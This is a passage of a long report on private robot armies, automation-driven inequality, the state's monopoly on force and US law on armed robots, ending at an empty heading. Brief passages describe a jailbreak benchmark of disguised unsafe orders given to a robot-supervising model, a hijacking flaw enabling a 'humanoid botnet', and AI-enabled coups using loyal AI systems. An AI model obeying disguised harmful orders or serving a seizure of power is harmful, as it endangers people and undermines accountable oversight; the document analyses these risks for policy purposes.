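# Private robot armies, the state, and property rights in an automated economy

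## The question and the argument behind it

A private robot army is a force of armed, software-directed machines commanded by a private owner. It needs few or no human fighters and is large enough to resist or threaten a government's troops. Writers on automation worry about such armies because they might affect how wealth is distributed. If machines come to do most work, the people who own them will receive most of the income, and everyone else will need another way to support themselves. The usual proposal is that governments tax the owners and give the money to everyone else, but an owner with an army could refuse to pay. So it matters whether a government would let a private person build one and, if it would not, what lets owners keep their productive machines at all.

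The economics blogger Noah Smith (2014) named this fear in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*. He writes that around 1400, mounted noblemen who had trained for war all their lives dominated battle, until guns let a farmer with two weeks' practice shoot them off their horses. For centuries afterwards, military success went to whoever could motivate large numbers of ordinary people to carry guns. Such people cost so little that they could wear down even industrial armies. Smith's example is how much more Afghanistan and Iraq cost the United States than they cost its opponents. He calls this condition People Power. He doesn't romanticise it, since Stalin and Mao used it too, though even they had to win some popular support to stay in power.

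Smith thinks the turning point will come when autonomous machines become more cost-effective than human infantry. From then on, a small group can fight without persuading anyone to fight for it, and it can ignore what the majority thinks. He was extrapolating from the drones of 2014, which people operated by remote control. He expected machines that could take on human opponents by themselves within a couple of decades.

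Smith is most alarmed by the combination of robot armies with inequality. Redistribution is the last-ditch answer to mass unemployment, but it means taxing the rich, and the "Robot Lords" are unlikely to stand for that. *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, the version of his essay on the news site Quartz, describes gated communities hardening into self-contained cantonments, where the rich have cheap robots to serve them and cheap robot armies to guard them. The ragged majority outside live on the edge of starvation because nobody needs their labour and they cannot go back to growing their own food, since robot swarms hold the farms and the mines. Smith compares the result to countries such as Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments live off natural resources more than off their people's work and spend heavily on preventing revolt. Robots would make that kind of repression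 cheaper. An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, later borrowed his phrase to describe an economy that runs on the demand of a tiny, very rich elite while everyone else is out of work.

Nine years after Smith, a writer using the name dr_s reached a similar conclusion from economics in *The benevolence of the butcher*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 8 April 2023. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. Industrial machinery multiplies what a worker can produce, perhaps by a thousand, but it produces nothing without workers. Its owners have therefore always needed workers, which has given workers something to bargain with. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, would end that dependence once it was combined with robots as capable as human bodies.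 Suppose, dr_s writes, that about 10,000 people end up with exclusive control of such machines. They could trade with one another and leave everybody else to fend for themselves. Strikes would fail because nobody would want the strikers' labour, and riots would fail because no robot soldier would take pity on the crowd and change sides.

In this version, the 10,000 stop dealing with the rest and don't have to conquer anyone. In both writers' accounts, the problem is whom the machines obey, not that they rebel. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income, but dr_s objects that this still amounts to trusting the butcher's benevolence.

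The opposing argument came from the comments under the post, which dr_s had written as a longer answer to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had commented on an earlier dr_s post with a slower arrival of AGI in mind. One reply disputed the word "benevolence". It argued that states collect taxes by threatening force, so people who live on tax revenue do not depend on a company's kindness. It added that governments have both the right and the motive to stop rich people from building large automated armies. If a famous billionaire began building thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes, the federal government would step in, and the defence establishment would watch him more closely the more plausible a takeover looked. American arms makers could already, in theory, equip a paramilitary force and overthrow their own government, but the reply considered this nowhere near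 feasible in practice. Others in the thread doubted that officials would find out in time, since machines would not inform on their commander as human recruits might.

Neither Smith's cantonments nor dr_s's trading circle has a government that acts. The reply restores the government and gives it an interest of its own. Much then depends on what a government is and what it means to own something, and neither is as obvious as it seems.

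### Force, title and possession

A state is the set of institutions (government, courts, police, army) that rules the people of a territory. Many other organisations also make rules and collect money. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished the state from them by defining it as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory.

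In Weber's definition, "monopoly" means that the state decides who may use force. A nightclub bouncer may push a drunk out of the door, and a householder may fight off a burglar, because the state's law allows it, and the state can narrow or withdraw that permission. "Legitimate" describes what people accept. A gang that runs a neighbourhood uses force there, but few people think it has the right to. "Successfully" makes statehood a matter of degree. A government that claims the monopoly while warlords hold half its provinces is only partly a state by Weber's test.

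If the owner of a private robot army can defy the courts with impunity, the state is no longer the only body in its territory that decides who may use force. A licensed private guard poses no such problem. Governments have put up with many arrangements between these two cases. This report uses "toleration" for all of them, meaning that a state does not suppress private force, whether because it has licensed the force, finds it useful, ignores it or is too weak to act.

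Ownership also involves both title, which is a claim to a thing that courts and police recognise, and possession, which is physical control of it. The same person usually has both. A thief who drives off in a car gains possession without title. A landlord who lets a flat lawfully gives up possession but keeps title, and the tenant can shut the landlord out.

It is harder to tell who possesses a machine when it runs on software. A farm manager standing among a thousand harvesting robots may be unable to make any of them move, while a person on another continent with the right passwords can send them all home. Title to the robots might lie with shareholders who have neither seen them nor held a password. dr_s argues that shares are only pieces of paper, and that if a handful of people control access to the AI systems, those people hold the power regardless of who owns the shares. One of the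 post's suggestions is therefore to give every citizen a piece of a cryptographic key without which nobody can give the machines an order. This would spread possession and not just title, although dr_s admits to having no clear idea how to make it work.

The same distinction between title and possession applies to the owners. In Smith's scenario, they possess the farms and mines because their robots guard them, so they don't need a court. An owner without an army has title and whatever he can protect with a lock and a few guards, and he calls the police when that fails. Another commenter in the thread said that capitalists today have little more than title and the expectation that law enforcement will take their side.

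### Three meanings of "automated property rights"

The phrase "automated property rights" can mean several things, and arguments about it go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Property rights can mean rights over machines. Somebody holds title to the robots, the data centres that run the AI systems, the software, and the land and minerals that the machines work on. These are ordinary property rights, but in the world that Smith and dr_s describe, the property they cover produces nearly everything that anyone consumes. Unlike a loom, which gave its owner a share in one trade and left the weavers with labour to sell, general-purpose machines would give their owners a share in all trades at once and leave other people with very little to offer in return.

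It can also mean rights that machines enforce, as when a drone patrols a warehouse fence or software shuts down a car because the buyer missed a payment. Today such devices mostly save their owners a trip to court or the cost of a watchman, and a person who thinks a device has wronged him can still sue. Enforcement machines range from privately owned guards, which only protect a site and are too weak to challenge a government, to the swarms around Smith's farms, which leave people with nobody to appeal to.

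The phrase can also mean rights that machines hold, in which case an AI system could own property, have a bank account and sue. Some legal scholars and philosophers take this idea seriously, but it raises separate problems about legal personhood and about what AI systems are. In both Smith's fear and the reply to dr_s, humans own everything, so the subject from here on is the ownership of machines and the use of machines to enforce ownership. The two overlap in practice, since the drone at the fence is somebody's property and also protects that person's other property.

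### The argument in six steps

The thought that governments would stop private robot armies leads somewhere its defenders may not expect. Followed through, it becomes an argument about who must share in the output of the machines:

1. When machines do most work, their owners receive most income, and other people depend on transfers, that is, on money, goods or shares that they have not earned by work or by owning capital.
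2. Owners could use machines to refuse those transfers by force.
3. A government would suppress such force.
4. Owners' titles therefore depend on the state.
5. A state will not enforce titles at the price of mass starvation and revolt.
6. So titles to automated capital will hold only if there is provision for everyone else.

Step 1 rests on the economics of wages. Suppose a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for two dollars. No employer has a reason to pay the clerk more than that, and if the machine's price drops to ten cents, the most the clerk can ask drops with it. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't need. As computing power expands, machines take over all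 of the bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay with people. People in this model can still have jobs, but their wages converge on the opportunity cost of computing resources, meaning what those resources could have earned in some other use.

That result does not guarantee that the wage will buy enough food. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how competition could push wages down until they barely cover the cost of keeping a worker going. If AGI can fully stand in for people, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which is probably less than a human being needs to survive. Epoch AI does not expect this to happen immediately in every case. Technical progress could make human labour more productive for a time, so that wages hold steady or even rise, but the pressure would return in the long run as progress slowed.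 *Economic Consequences of AGI*, an index page on LessWrong, recounts a related result by the economist Robin Hanson about emulated human brains running on computers. If anyone may copy them without restriction, their wages fall to subsistence. Once people cannot live on wages, either a great many of them must own some capital or they must receive benefits. Step 1 supposes that ownership stays narrow, so most people would have to rely on benefits.

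Step 2, Smith's contribution, is a claim about what owners could do. Rich people have always been able to hire guards, but human guards want wages, have relatives among the people they are told to keep out, and may refuse to fire. Obedient machines have none of these problems, so an owner's ability to refuse a tax collector would depend on how many machines the owner has.

Step 3 comes from the reply to dr_s. "Suppress" here covers anything that keeps private force too weak to defy the state, from banning certain weapons to seizing a factory. A guard robot at a warehouse gate need not trigger suppression. The step combines two claims, that a government would want to suppress private force and that it would succeed. It does not cover what governments might do with their own robots. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that military and government leaders could replace their human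 staff with AI systems loyal only to them and seize power with hardly any human supporters.

The argument gets from step 3 to step 4 by elimination. Someone has to keep hungry people away from the machines that grow the food. If the owners may not use a private army, the police and courts must do it, and the value of the owners' legal title to the machines then depends on the state's willingness to enforce it.

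Step 5 is that this willingness has a limit. In ordinary times a state can enforce a property title with little effort, through a court order and an occasional eviction. Where most people can earn nothing, it would have to keep starving crowds off working farms, week after week. The step rests on two assumptions. The first is that such people would revolt, because, as a participant in the thread argued, people with a fair degree of material security seldom gamble on a revolution, but those close to starvation have much less to lose. The second is that a government facing revolt would sooner change the terms of ownership than fight. dr_s, who holds that riots against robots are pointless, has a reason to reject this step. Smith's scenario departs from the argument earlier, at step 3, because no government in it disarms the Robot Lords.

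The conclusion in step 6 is a prediction about what states will do, not a moral claim that the owners deserve to lose their machines or that the poor have a right to them. It is also not a prediction of expropriation, the outright taking of property by a state, since owners could pay and still keep their titles. "Provision" could mean taxing the owners and handing out the money, or distributing shares in the companies. A government could also own some of the machines itself and use what they earn, in which case it would have no owner to threaten.

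## When a fleet of machines becomes an army

To stop private robot armies, a government has to be able to tell one from a warehouse full of self-driving forklifts, and so does anyone arguing about whether a government would stop them. People use the term "robot army" loosely, and Elon Musk has applied it to robots that Tesla had barely begun to make. Four tests distinguish what Smith feared from other ways a private person might own many machines.

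To count as an army, a fleet of machines must be able to harm people or keep them out of a place. Guns are the most obvious way to do this, but a row of heavy robots that can hold a gate shut against a crowd has some of the same power. One private individual, or a few acting together, must also be able to direct all the machines without anyone else's agreement. The fleet must be large enough to matter against the government's own forces, and that size varies by country. Two hundred armed robots might overwhelm the police of a small island but would barely trouble the United States Army. The last test is how easily working machines could be converted for fighting, which depends on what their owner would have to add or switch off and how long that would take. A fleet that could be converted in a week worries a government more than one that would need two years and a new factory.

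A hundred patrol robots around a data centre can keep people out, and one owner controls them, but they are too few to defy a state, so they count as guard machines. That label depends on whether one counts the robots at a single site or all those under the same control. A company with a hundred such robots at each of 500 sites has 50,000 of them, and if one control room can order them all to leave their posts, the company can use them as a single force. An inspector who visits only one site will not see this.

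A factory fleet can be very large and still harmless, because nobody has given the robots weapons or the software to use them on people. Whether it could become an army depends almost entirely on how easily both could be added. The biggest security firms employ hundreds of thousands of human guards, as many people as some armies, but a chief executive couldn't rely on them to storm a ministry because each guard would decide whether to obey.

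An arms maker with 200 finished American Abrams tanks in its yard would need 800 trained people willing to attack their own government before it could use them all in a coup, because each tank needs a crew of four. Robots remove the need for crews. If the maker has armed, charged robots in the yard and runs the software that directs them, it has a force before any customer collects them. If it can still send them new software after the sale, it may keep that force even after delivery.

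### What changes when the fighters are machines

To raise a human army, thousands of people must each decide to join. Suppose a plotter needs 1,000 fighters and each has a 1% chance of backing out or talking to the police. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay loyal and silent is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If robots do the fighting and the plotter needs only ten engineers, the chance is about 90%, however many robots there are. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty of recruiting people, because plotters choose their friends and ordinary soldiers often don't learn they are part of a coup until it has begun. Unlike robots, though, those soldiers can still stop when they find out.

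People also desert once the fighting starts. A government facing human rebels can offer an amnesty, appeal to them over the radio, or wait for their pay to run out. None of this works on robots, which keep going until they break, run out of power or receive a different order.

In a human army, an order passes down through officers, any of whom can delay or weaken it. A robot's owner can send the same instruction to every unit at once as an ordinary software update. This makes the army easier to command but also easier to steal. According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026), a US government security assessment described a flaw in certain humanoid robots that let an attacker take one over and use it to scan for others nearby. The assessment warned that such a flaw could have produced a self-spreading "humanoid botnet", a network of robots controlled by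 one attacker. Security researchers had also found what looked like a pre-installed backdoor in Chinese robot dogs that gave full access to their cameras and controls. An owner who replaces soldiers with robots therefore trades the risk of mutiny for the risk of hacking, including by governments, which employ many hackers.

A robot army still needs people to write its software, fix its joints and deliver spare parts, and those people can refuse. When the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries turned from factory robots towards weapons in 2025, at least two employees quit, a former employee told Focal News (*SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, 2026). They objected before the robots were useful in combat, when leaving the company was far less dangerous than leaving an army. But an owner can replace a few engineers more easily than a few thousand soldiers.

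The robot's own software might refuse too. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a Google DeepMind test with hundreds of orders that disguise an unsafe request. Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the company's robots, resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier model. This improvement helps protect people against a stranger who tries to talk a robot into hurting somebody, but much less against the robot's owner. Whoever trains the model decides what it refuses, so an owner who could retrain or replace it would not need to trick it.

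### Tesla's "robot army"

The best-known use of the phrase "robot army" by an owner came on Tesla's quarterly investor call in October 2025, when Elon Musk said he didn't feel comfortable building one at Tesla if shareholders might then oust him. He was defending a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock against ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. Fore (2025) reported in *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* that Musk wanted "a strong influence" over the robots, though not control of them. He thought a voting share in the mid-twenties per cent would be about right, since the other shareholders could still fire him if he went "insane". He had asked for roughly the same share in early 2024, when he wrote that without it he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla.

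In November 2025 more than three-quarters of Tesla's shareholders approved the plan, according to DW's *Musk's trillion dollar pay deal hinges on humanoid robots* (2025). To collect the full payout, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion, put a million robotaxis on the road and produce a million Optimus humanoid robots a year. DW reports that his share of the votes could then rise from 13% to 25%, while Fore puts his possible stake at nearly 29%. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, opposed the plan because of his growing control over the company. One shareholder who voted for it told Bloomberg that she would rather Musk than anyone else had "the keys to an army of bots".

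Musk probably used "army" to mean only a very large number of robots. The Optimus prototypes had performed basic tasks, but Tesla had not armed them, and there were nowhere near a million. His remarks are still useful for the command test because he was asking for shareholder votes, which give no direct control over the robots. A block of votes helps to choose the directors, who can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive directs the staff who run the software, and would do so even if he owned no shares.

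So his safeguard against his own insanity has a weak point. If the board dismissed a chief executive who controlled a million robots, the outcome would depend on who held the passwords and whether the board could change them before he used them, whereas in a human army it would depend on whom the soldiers chose to follow. A company could prepare for this by splitting the authority to issue updates among several people. Giving the chief executive a larger voting stake would not split that authority, and it would make him harder to dismiss.

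Customer ownership may not rule out a private army either. If Tesla sold one robot to each of a million households and kept the power to update them all, anyone worried about a private army would have to count the robots as one fleet, even though each household owned its own.

### Foundation's robots for war

Unlike Optimus, Foundation's robots have a military purpose, but the company has hardly any of them. Its co-founder and chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Marcus that he would build armed humanoids "tomorrow" if the US military asked (*Robot soldiers are being built in America to fight tomorrow's wars*). Many leading robotics companies had pledged in 2022 not to arm their machines. Foundation has also pitched its robots to the Department of Homeland Security to patrol the Mexican border (Wilkins, 2026, *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*).

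Foundation first trains its robots on dangerous outdoor jobs, then uses data from places such as warehouses and shipyards to train them for war zones, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Hindustan Times as *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. Much of what an army needs done is fetching and carrying, so this training could plausibly carry over to supply work, but it is less clear that shipyard work would teach a robot to fight.

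Pathak has almost complete control of Foundation. He is the only member of its board and holds most of the shares, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What is the humanoid robot startup backed by Eric Trump?*, and this has made prospective investors uneasy. Musk wanted Tesla's shareholders to keep the power to dismiss him, but nobody at Foundation has that power over Pathak.

But by September 2026 the company had deployed about ten robots. It could build 300 to 500 a year, and Pathak conceded that an earlier goal of 10,000 by the end of 2026 had been "pretty ambitious". On 30 October it failed to pay its staff.

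Even Foundation's modest record is disputed. Several outlets reported that it had tested two robots in Ukraine and won $24 million in Pentagon contracts. Focal News found a journalist who had travelled with the team and said the robots never crossed the border, and a Ukrainian defence technology body confirmed that no demonstration took place. Federal spending records list no $24 million contract with Foundation, only four contracts with a subsidiary, worth $3.22 million in total. This evidence is specific and outweighs the company's account. Foundation is a very small weapons company that hopes to sell to governments. It would become a private army only if it built thousands of armed robots and kept control of them.

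### A ban on unarmed robots

On 28 July 2026 the United States began treating robots without weapons as a security risk. The telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and four-legged robots, to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for import or sale. The ban does not apply to robots that people already own, models approved earlier or anything the federal government buys, and the Department of War can grant exemptions.

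The legal definition covers much more than machines that resemble soldiers. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026), it applies to mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, operate at a distance from a human supervisor, and have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls functions such as movement or data collection. This includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, as an FCC spokesperson confirmed to reporters. The definition excludes fixed factory arms and road vehicles, although a two-tonne car can hurt someone or block a road without a weapon.

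The inclusion of vacuum cleaners on such a list suggests that the government is worried about who can give them orders. The security assessment said that hostile actors could use data from the robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". It cited a French programmer who had reportedly accessed data from thousands of robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company DJI. Of the four tests, the United States acted on command and possible misuse, and did not wait for weapons or large numbers.

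That partly supports the view that governments will act early, but the ban depends on where a robot was made, not on how many robots one person controls. It can apply to a single imported lawn mower but would not apply to a million American-made humanoids controlled by one billionaire. According to the Hindustan Times report, the ban was part of an effort to create a domestic robotics industry that officials called critical to "dominating on the battlefield". If the effort succeeds, American companies will own larger fleets with the government's encouragement.

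### From workers to soldiers

If one owner controlled a million general-purpose robots and could convert 5% of them into a fighting force, that force would have 50,000 robots. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share.

The fleet sizes are less far-fetched, at least as plans. An AFP report published by TAG24, *Humanoid robots manufactured abroad banned by Trump administration*, gives the output that several companies have reached or hope to reach at their American plants. The table applies the same 5% to one year's production and includes Foundation's current capacity for comparison.

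| Maker and plant | Robots a year, planned or possible | 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Austin | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Tesla, Fremont | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Hyundai, planned US factory | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Agility Robotics, Salem | 10,000 | 500 |
| Foundation, San Francisco | 300–500 | 15–25 |

Only Tesla's plans call for enough robots to form a force that a large state would notice, and Tesla has yet to show that it can build that many. For the richest owners, production would be a bigger obstacle than money. Foundation leases its robots for $100,000 a year each, so 50,000 would cost $5 billion a year, and Musk was worth about $455 billion in October 2025. But at Foundation's top rate of production, building 50,000 robots would take a century.

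The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, so 50,000 robots would equal roughly 4% of them, even if one robot could do the work of one soldier. That number is much larger relative to the forces that have carried out coups. Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in May 1961 with about 3,500 soldiers from an army of some 600,000. A fleet of 70,000 robots would supply 3,500 at the 5% rate.

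The comparison with coups makes a private robot army look stronger than it would be. Park's soldiers belonged to the army whose government they overthrew, and most of the other troops neither joined them nor fought them. Coups usually succeed this way, with a small force seizing the capital and everyone else concluding that the matter is settled. If a businessman sent robots, the army would have a strong reason to fight, and it has aircraft and artillery. Comparing the robots with all 1.3 million active-duty troops, on the other hand, makes the robots look too weak, because many of those troops work in support jobs or serve overseas, and they could not all reach Washington by the next morning. A private force of 50,000 might therefore do great damage in a city for a day but lose the war within a week.

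Multiplying a fleet by a percentage also leaves out what the robots would need to fight. The owner would need 50,000 weapons, ammunition, and software that could aim the weapons. He would need electricity, which the state can cut off. A robot that runs for two hours on a charge can walk for one hour before it has to turn back, unless someone has put a charger or a spare battery farther on. Robots break down, so he would need spare parts, and even Foundation buys some of its parts from China. He would also need a way to reach his robots after the government had jammed their radio links or ordered the phone companies to disconnect them. More autonomous robots would need less contact, but he could not easily correct them if they attacked the wrong building.

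These needs also explain the 5%. If a million robots are identical, new software that lets one fight would work on all of them, so the share that can fight depends on how many the owner can arm, charge, repair and keep in contact with. That share could jump if he quietly stocked up on batteries and guns, and it could fall to almost nothing if the police found his stockpile.

### What robots can do now

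In late 2026 the best humanoids can do useful factory work. On 10 November Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model, along with a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind also tried the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including tying a ribbon on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier versions, depending on the task. The model also runs a different kind of robot, with two-fingered grippers.

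That flexibility matters for conversion because an owner could move skills from one body to another without starting again. A single robot can also involve several companies. In the Mercedes trial, Mercedes ran the factory, Apptronik built the machine, and Google DeepMind supplied the model, which it offers only to partners. A car maker that wanted to use such robots against the police would have to get the model to carry out the task or find another one.

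Google DeepMind also used its language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to speed up development. According to Infobae, the model generated thousands of simulations from one real scene and helped investigate why tasks failed. An owner with a model like that might need fewer engineers to teach working robots a new job, which would leave fewer people in a position to refuse.

The Mercedes trial casts some doubt on the strongest scepticism about humanoid robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in September 2025, as DW reported, that it was "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as cheaply and as well as people within decades. Fourteen months later one was doing a single manual task on a live production line, though nobody has reported what it cost. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was a decade or more behind what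 the market expects. He could draw on Foundation's demonstrations, including one in July in which its Phantom MK-1 robot had not managed to load mortar shells after 15 minutes.

A Marine veteran who watched a video of the mortar demonstration said the job needed an automatic turret, not a humanoid. His point applies to the whole subject, since most robots already used in war are flying drones and ground vehicles. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* casts doubt on whether replacing infantry with ground robots will break the stalemate there, but Ukraine uses them anyway, and the US Army is testing its own. A private owner would probably copy those machines before sending a humanoid into battle.

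Humanoids might be more useful to him for keeping people out, since holding a gate takes far less dexterity than tying a ribbon. But the robot would have to stay upright while people push it, for hours and in all weathers, and Thubron reports in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* that the Phantom MK-1 was not waterproof.

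## What the law says about privately owned robotic force

Legislators and judges made most of the law on private armies with human gunmen in mind. That law covers four activities: owning weapons, organising an armed body, using force, and hiring it out. A government can allow one of these and ban another. An American collector may own a hundred rifles, but in many states he would commit a crime if he armed a hundred friends with them and drilled the group as a private regiment. A licensed guard may carry a pistol for pay and still go to prison for shooting a fleeing shoplifter.

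The law on using force already covers a crude guard machine. In 1967, after repeated break-ins at his empty Iowa farmhouse, Edward Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. The gun shot Marvin Katko in the leg when he came to steal old bottles and jars. No one disputed Briney's right to own the shotgun, but in *Katko v. Briney* (1971) the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award to Katko because an owner may not set a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. Briney could not lawfully have shot Katko for stealing bottles and jars if he had been in the room.

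A warehouse owner whose drone shot trespassers would presumably lose in the same way, but an owner whose robot only stood in the doorway probably would not, since American law generally lets owners use reasonable, non-deadly force to keep people out.

### Militias, guns and drones in the United States

In 1879 Herman Presser rode through Chicago with a cavalry sword, leading about 400 rifle-carrying members of the Lehr und Wehr Verein, a German-American workers' association. Illinois law forbade any "body of men" outside the official forces to form a military company, or to drill or parade with arms in a town, without the governor's licence. A court fined Presser $10, and he took his appeal to the US Supreme Court, arguing that the law violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms.

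Presser lost his case in the Supreme Court, which held in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) that the Second Amendment restrained only the federal government. *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010) ended that rule by applying the amendment to the states. But *Presser* also held that a ban on private military companies does not infringe the right to bear arms, and that holding still stands. The majority in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the leading modern case on gun rights, read *Presser* as establishing that the amendment "does not prevent the prohibition of private paramilitary organizations".

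States are therefore free to ban private armies, and many do. Vermont passed a law in 2023 after a long dispute over a private training camp. It forbids teaching someone to use weapons when the teacher knows, or should know, that the student intends to use them in a civil disorder.

Robots fit badly into laws like these. One owner with 50,000 machines is not a body of men, and an engineer who trains a robot to shoot has not taught another person. A judge might read the words more broadly, but courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Even seditious conspiracy and treason may not cover an owner who acts alone. Seditious conspiracy requires at least two people, and Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1807 that levying war against the United States, which is treason, requires an actual assembly of men. Prosecutors could still charge an owner who attacked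 the government with murder and other crimes, but those charges would come after the attack.

*Heller* also bears on what an individual may own. The Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s ban on keeping handguns at home. It said the amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes such as self-defence, and it accepted a tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual" ones. An armed robot is dangerous and, for now, unusual. The Court also took "bear" to mean carrying a weapon, and it is hard to see how that could apply to a robot. So a legislature could probably ban armed robots today. Later cases require gun restrictions to fit the country's historical tradition, but *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) allows a modern law, such as a ban on armed robots, to follow the principle of an old one without copying it.

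Armed guard robots could become harder to ban once they are no longer "unusual". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Heller*, pointed out that under the majority's test a government must ban a very dangerous new self-defence weapon before it becomes popular or lose the power to do so. If homeowners bought millions of armed guard robots before any legislature acted, they would have a much stronger case for a constitutional right to keep them than they have now.

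Federal law already makes an army's usual weapons hard to get. Since 1934 owners have had to register machine guns and pay a $200 tax on each transfer. Private citizens cannot buy machine guns made after 19 May 1986, though licensed manufacturers may still make new ones for government customers. Bombs, grenades, missiles and most guns with a bore of more than half an inch count as "destructive devices", which private citizens may own if they register them and pay the same tax. They also need a federal permit to acquire explosives. In 2025 Congress cut the tax on silencers and short-barrelled rifles to zero but kept it at $200 for machine guns and destructive devices.

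An owner who wanted to arm 50,000 robots would therefore have to use semi-automatic rifles, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger. Federal law does not limit how many of these a person may own, though some states ban common models. A robot could pull the trigger very fast, which might legally make the rifle a machine gun. The federal definition covers a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". In *United States v. Camp* (2003), the defendant had fitted a rifle with a motor that worked the trigger repeatedly when he pressed a switch. A federal appeals court decided that the switch was the real trigger, so the rifle was a machine gun. An owner whose single command set off thirty shots would be in a similar position. If the robot's software chose each shot separately, the owner could cite *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), in which the Supreme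 Court read the definition narrowly and excluded bump stocks, devices that help a shooter fire a semi-automatic rifle rapidly.

Congress has passed a specific ban on only one kind of armed robot, the drone. Section 363 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the agency's authorisation, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The ban applies only to operating such a drone, so owning any number of them does not violate it. It also does not cover robots that walk or roll.

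### The Massachusetts bill

Sellers in the United States already offer robots fitted with flamethrowers, and people have mounted machine guns on robot dogs, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would ban armed machines both on the ground and in the air. It defines a robotic device as a mobile device that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, either on command or in response to sensor data. The bill sets no minimum weight, unlike the federal import ban of July 2026. It defines a weapon as any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person".

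The word "designed" may matter in court. The bill its sponsors originally filed (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025) listed flamethrowers as an example of a weapon, but H.5444 does not. Flamethrowers could still fall under the general definition, but a seller could now argue that he designed his to burn weeds.

H.5444 would criminalize knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot with a weapon on it. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in prison, with no probation or parole during the first 18 months. A second offence would carry five to seven years, and a fourth would carry ten to fifteen. The bill is far harsher than the federal drone law, and it would cover the thousand armed drones in the shed.

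The other two prohibitions apply even to unarmed robots. They would bar anyone from using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain a person. The maximum penalty is two and a half years in a house of correction and a $1,000 fine for a first offence, and ten years in state prison and a $15,000 fine for a repeat offence. A robot that grips a trespasser's arm restrains him, but a row of robots across a gate probably doesn't, because he can turn round and leave. The owner of an automated farm could therefore probably still use unarmed robots to keep hungry people out.

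Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue for damages or ask a judge to order the owner to stop, and a plaintiff who won would recover legal fees. A worker pinned against a wall by a warehouse robot would not need to persuade a prosecutor to take on the town's largest employer. A lawsuit would be much less useful against an owner whose robots could stop the sheriff from enforcing the judgment.

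The bill exempts the US Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard. Defence companies are exempt for robots covered by a contract with the department. The state attorney general could grant them waivers for other robots, and could also issue waivers for education, entertainment, and testing ways to stop people arming robots without permission. Police could use armed robots to dispose of bombs, to destroy property when somebody faces imminent death or serious injury, and to train for these jobs. They would need a warrant wherever a human officer would need one, and would have to report every use.

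The exemption for defence companies covers an arms maker that has built robots but not yet delivered them. It could lawfully hold 10,000 armed machines under a federal contract, and the bill doesn't specify who holds the passwords or how soon the company must deliver. Federal contracts might contain such conditions. If they do not, the exempt company would be better placed than any other to become a private army, because it would already lawfully own the robots.

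According to the Franklin Observer's *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*, Michael Day described two criminal cases when he argued for the bill in the House. Police caught a Tennessee man in November 2024 while he was preparing to attack an electrical substation with a bomb on a drone. In May 2026 an Arizona teenager received a prison sentence for planning to set off an explosive attached to a drone at a Phoenix pride parade. Both cases involved a lone person and an improvised bomb, and the authorities dealt with both under existing laws. Day's examples support a ban on arming robots, but they reveal little about whether legislators have considered a rich person who owns a fleet of robots.

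### Why near-unanimous votes have not produced a law

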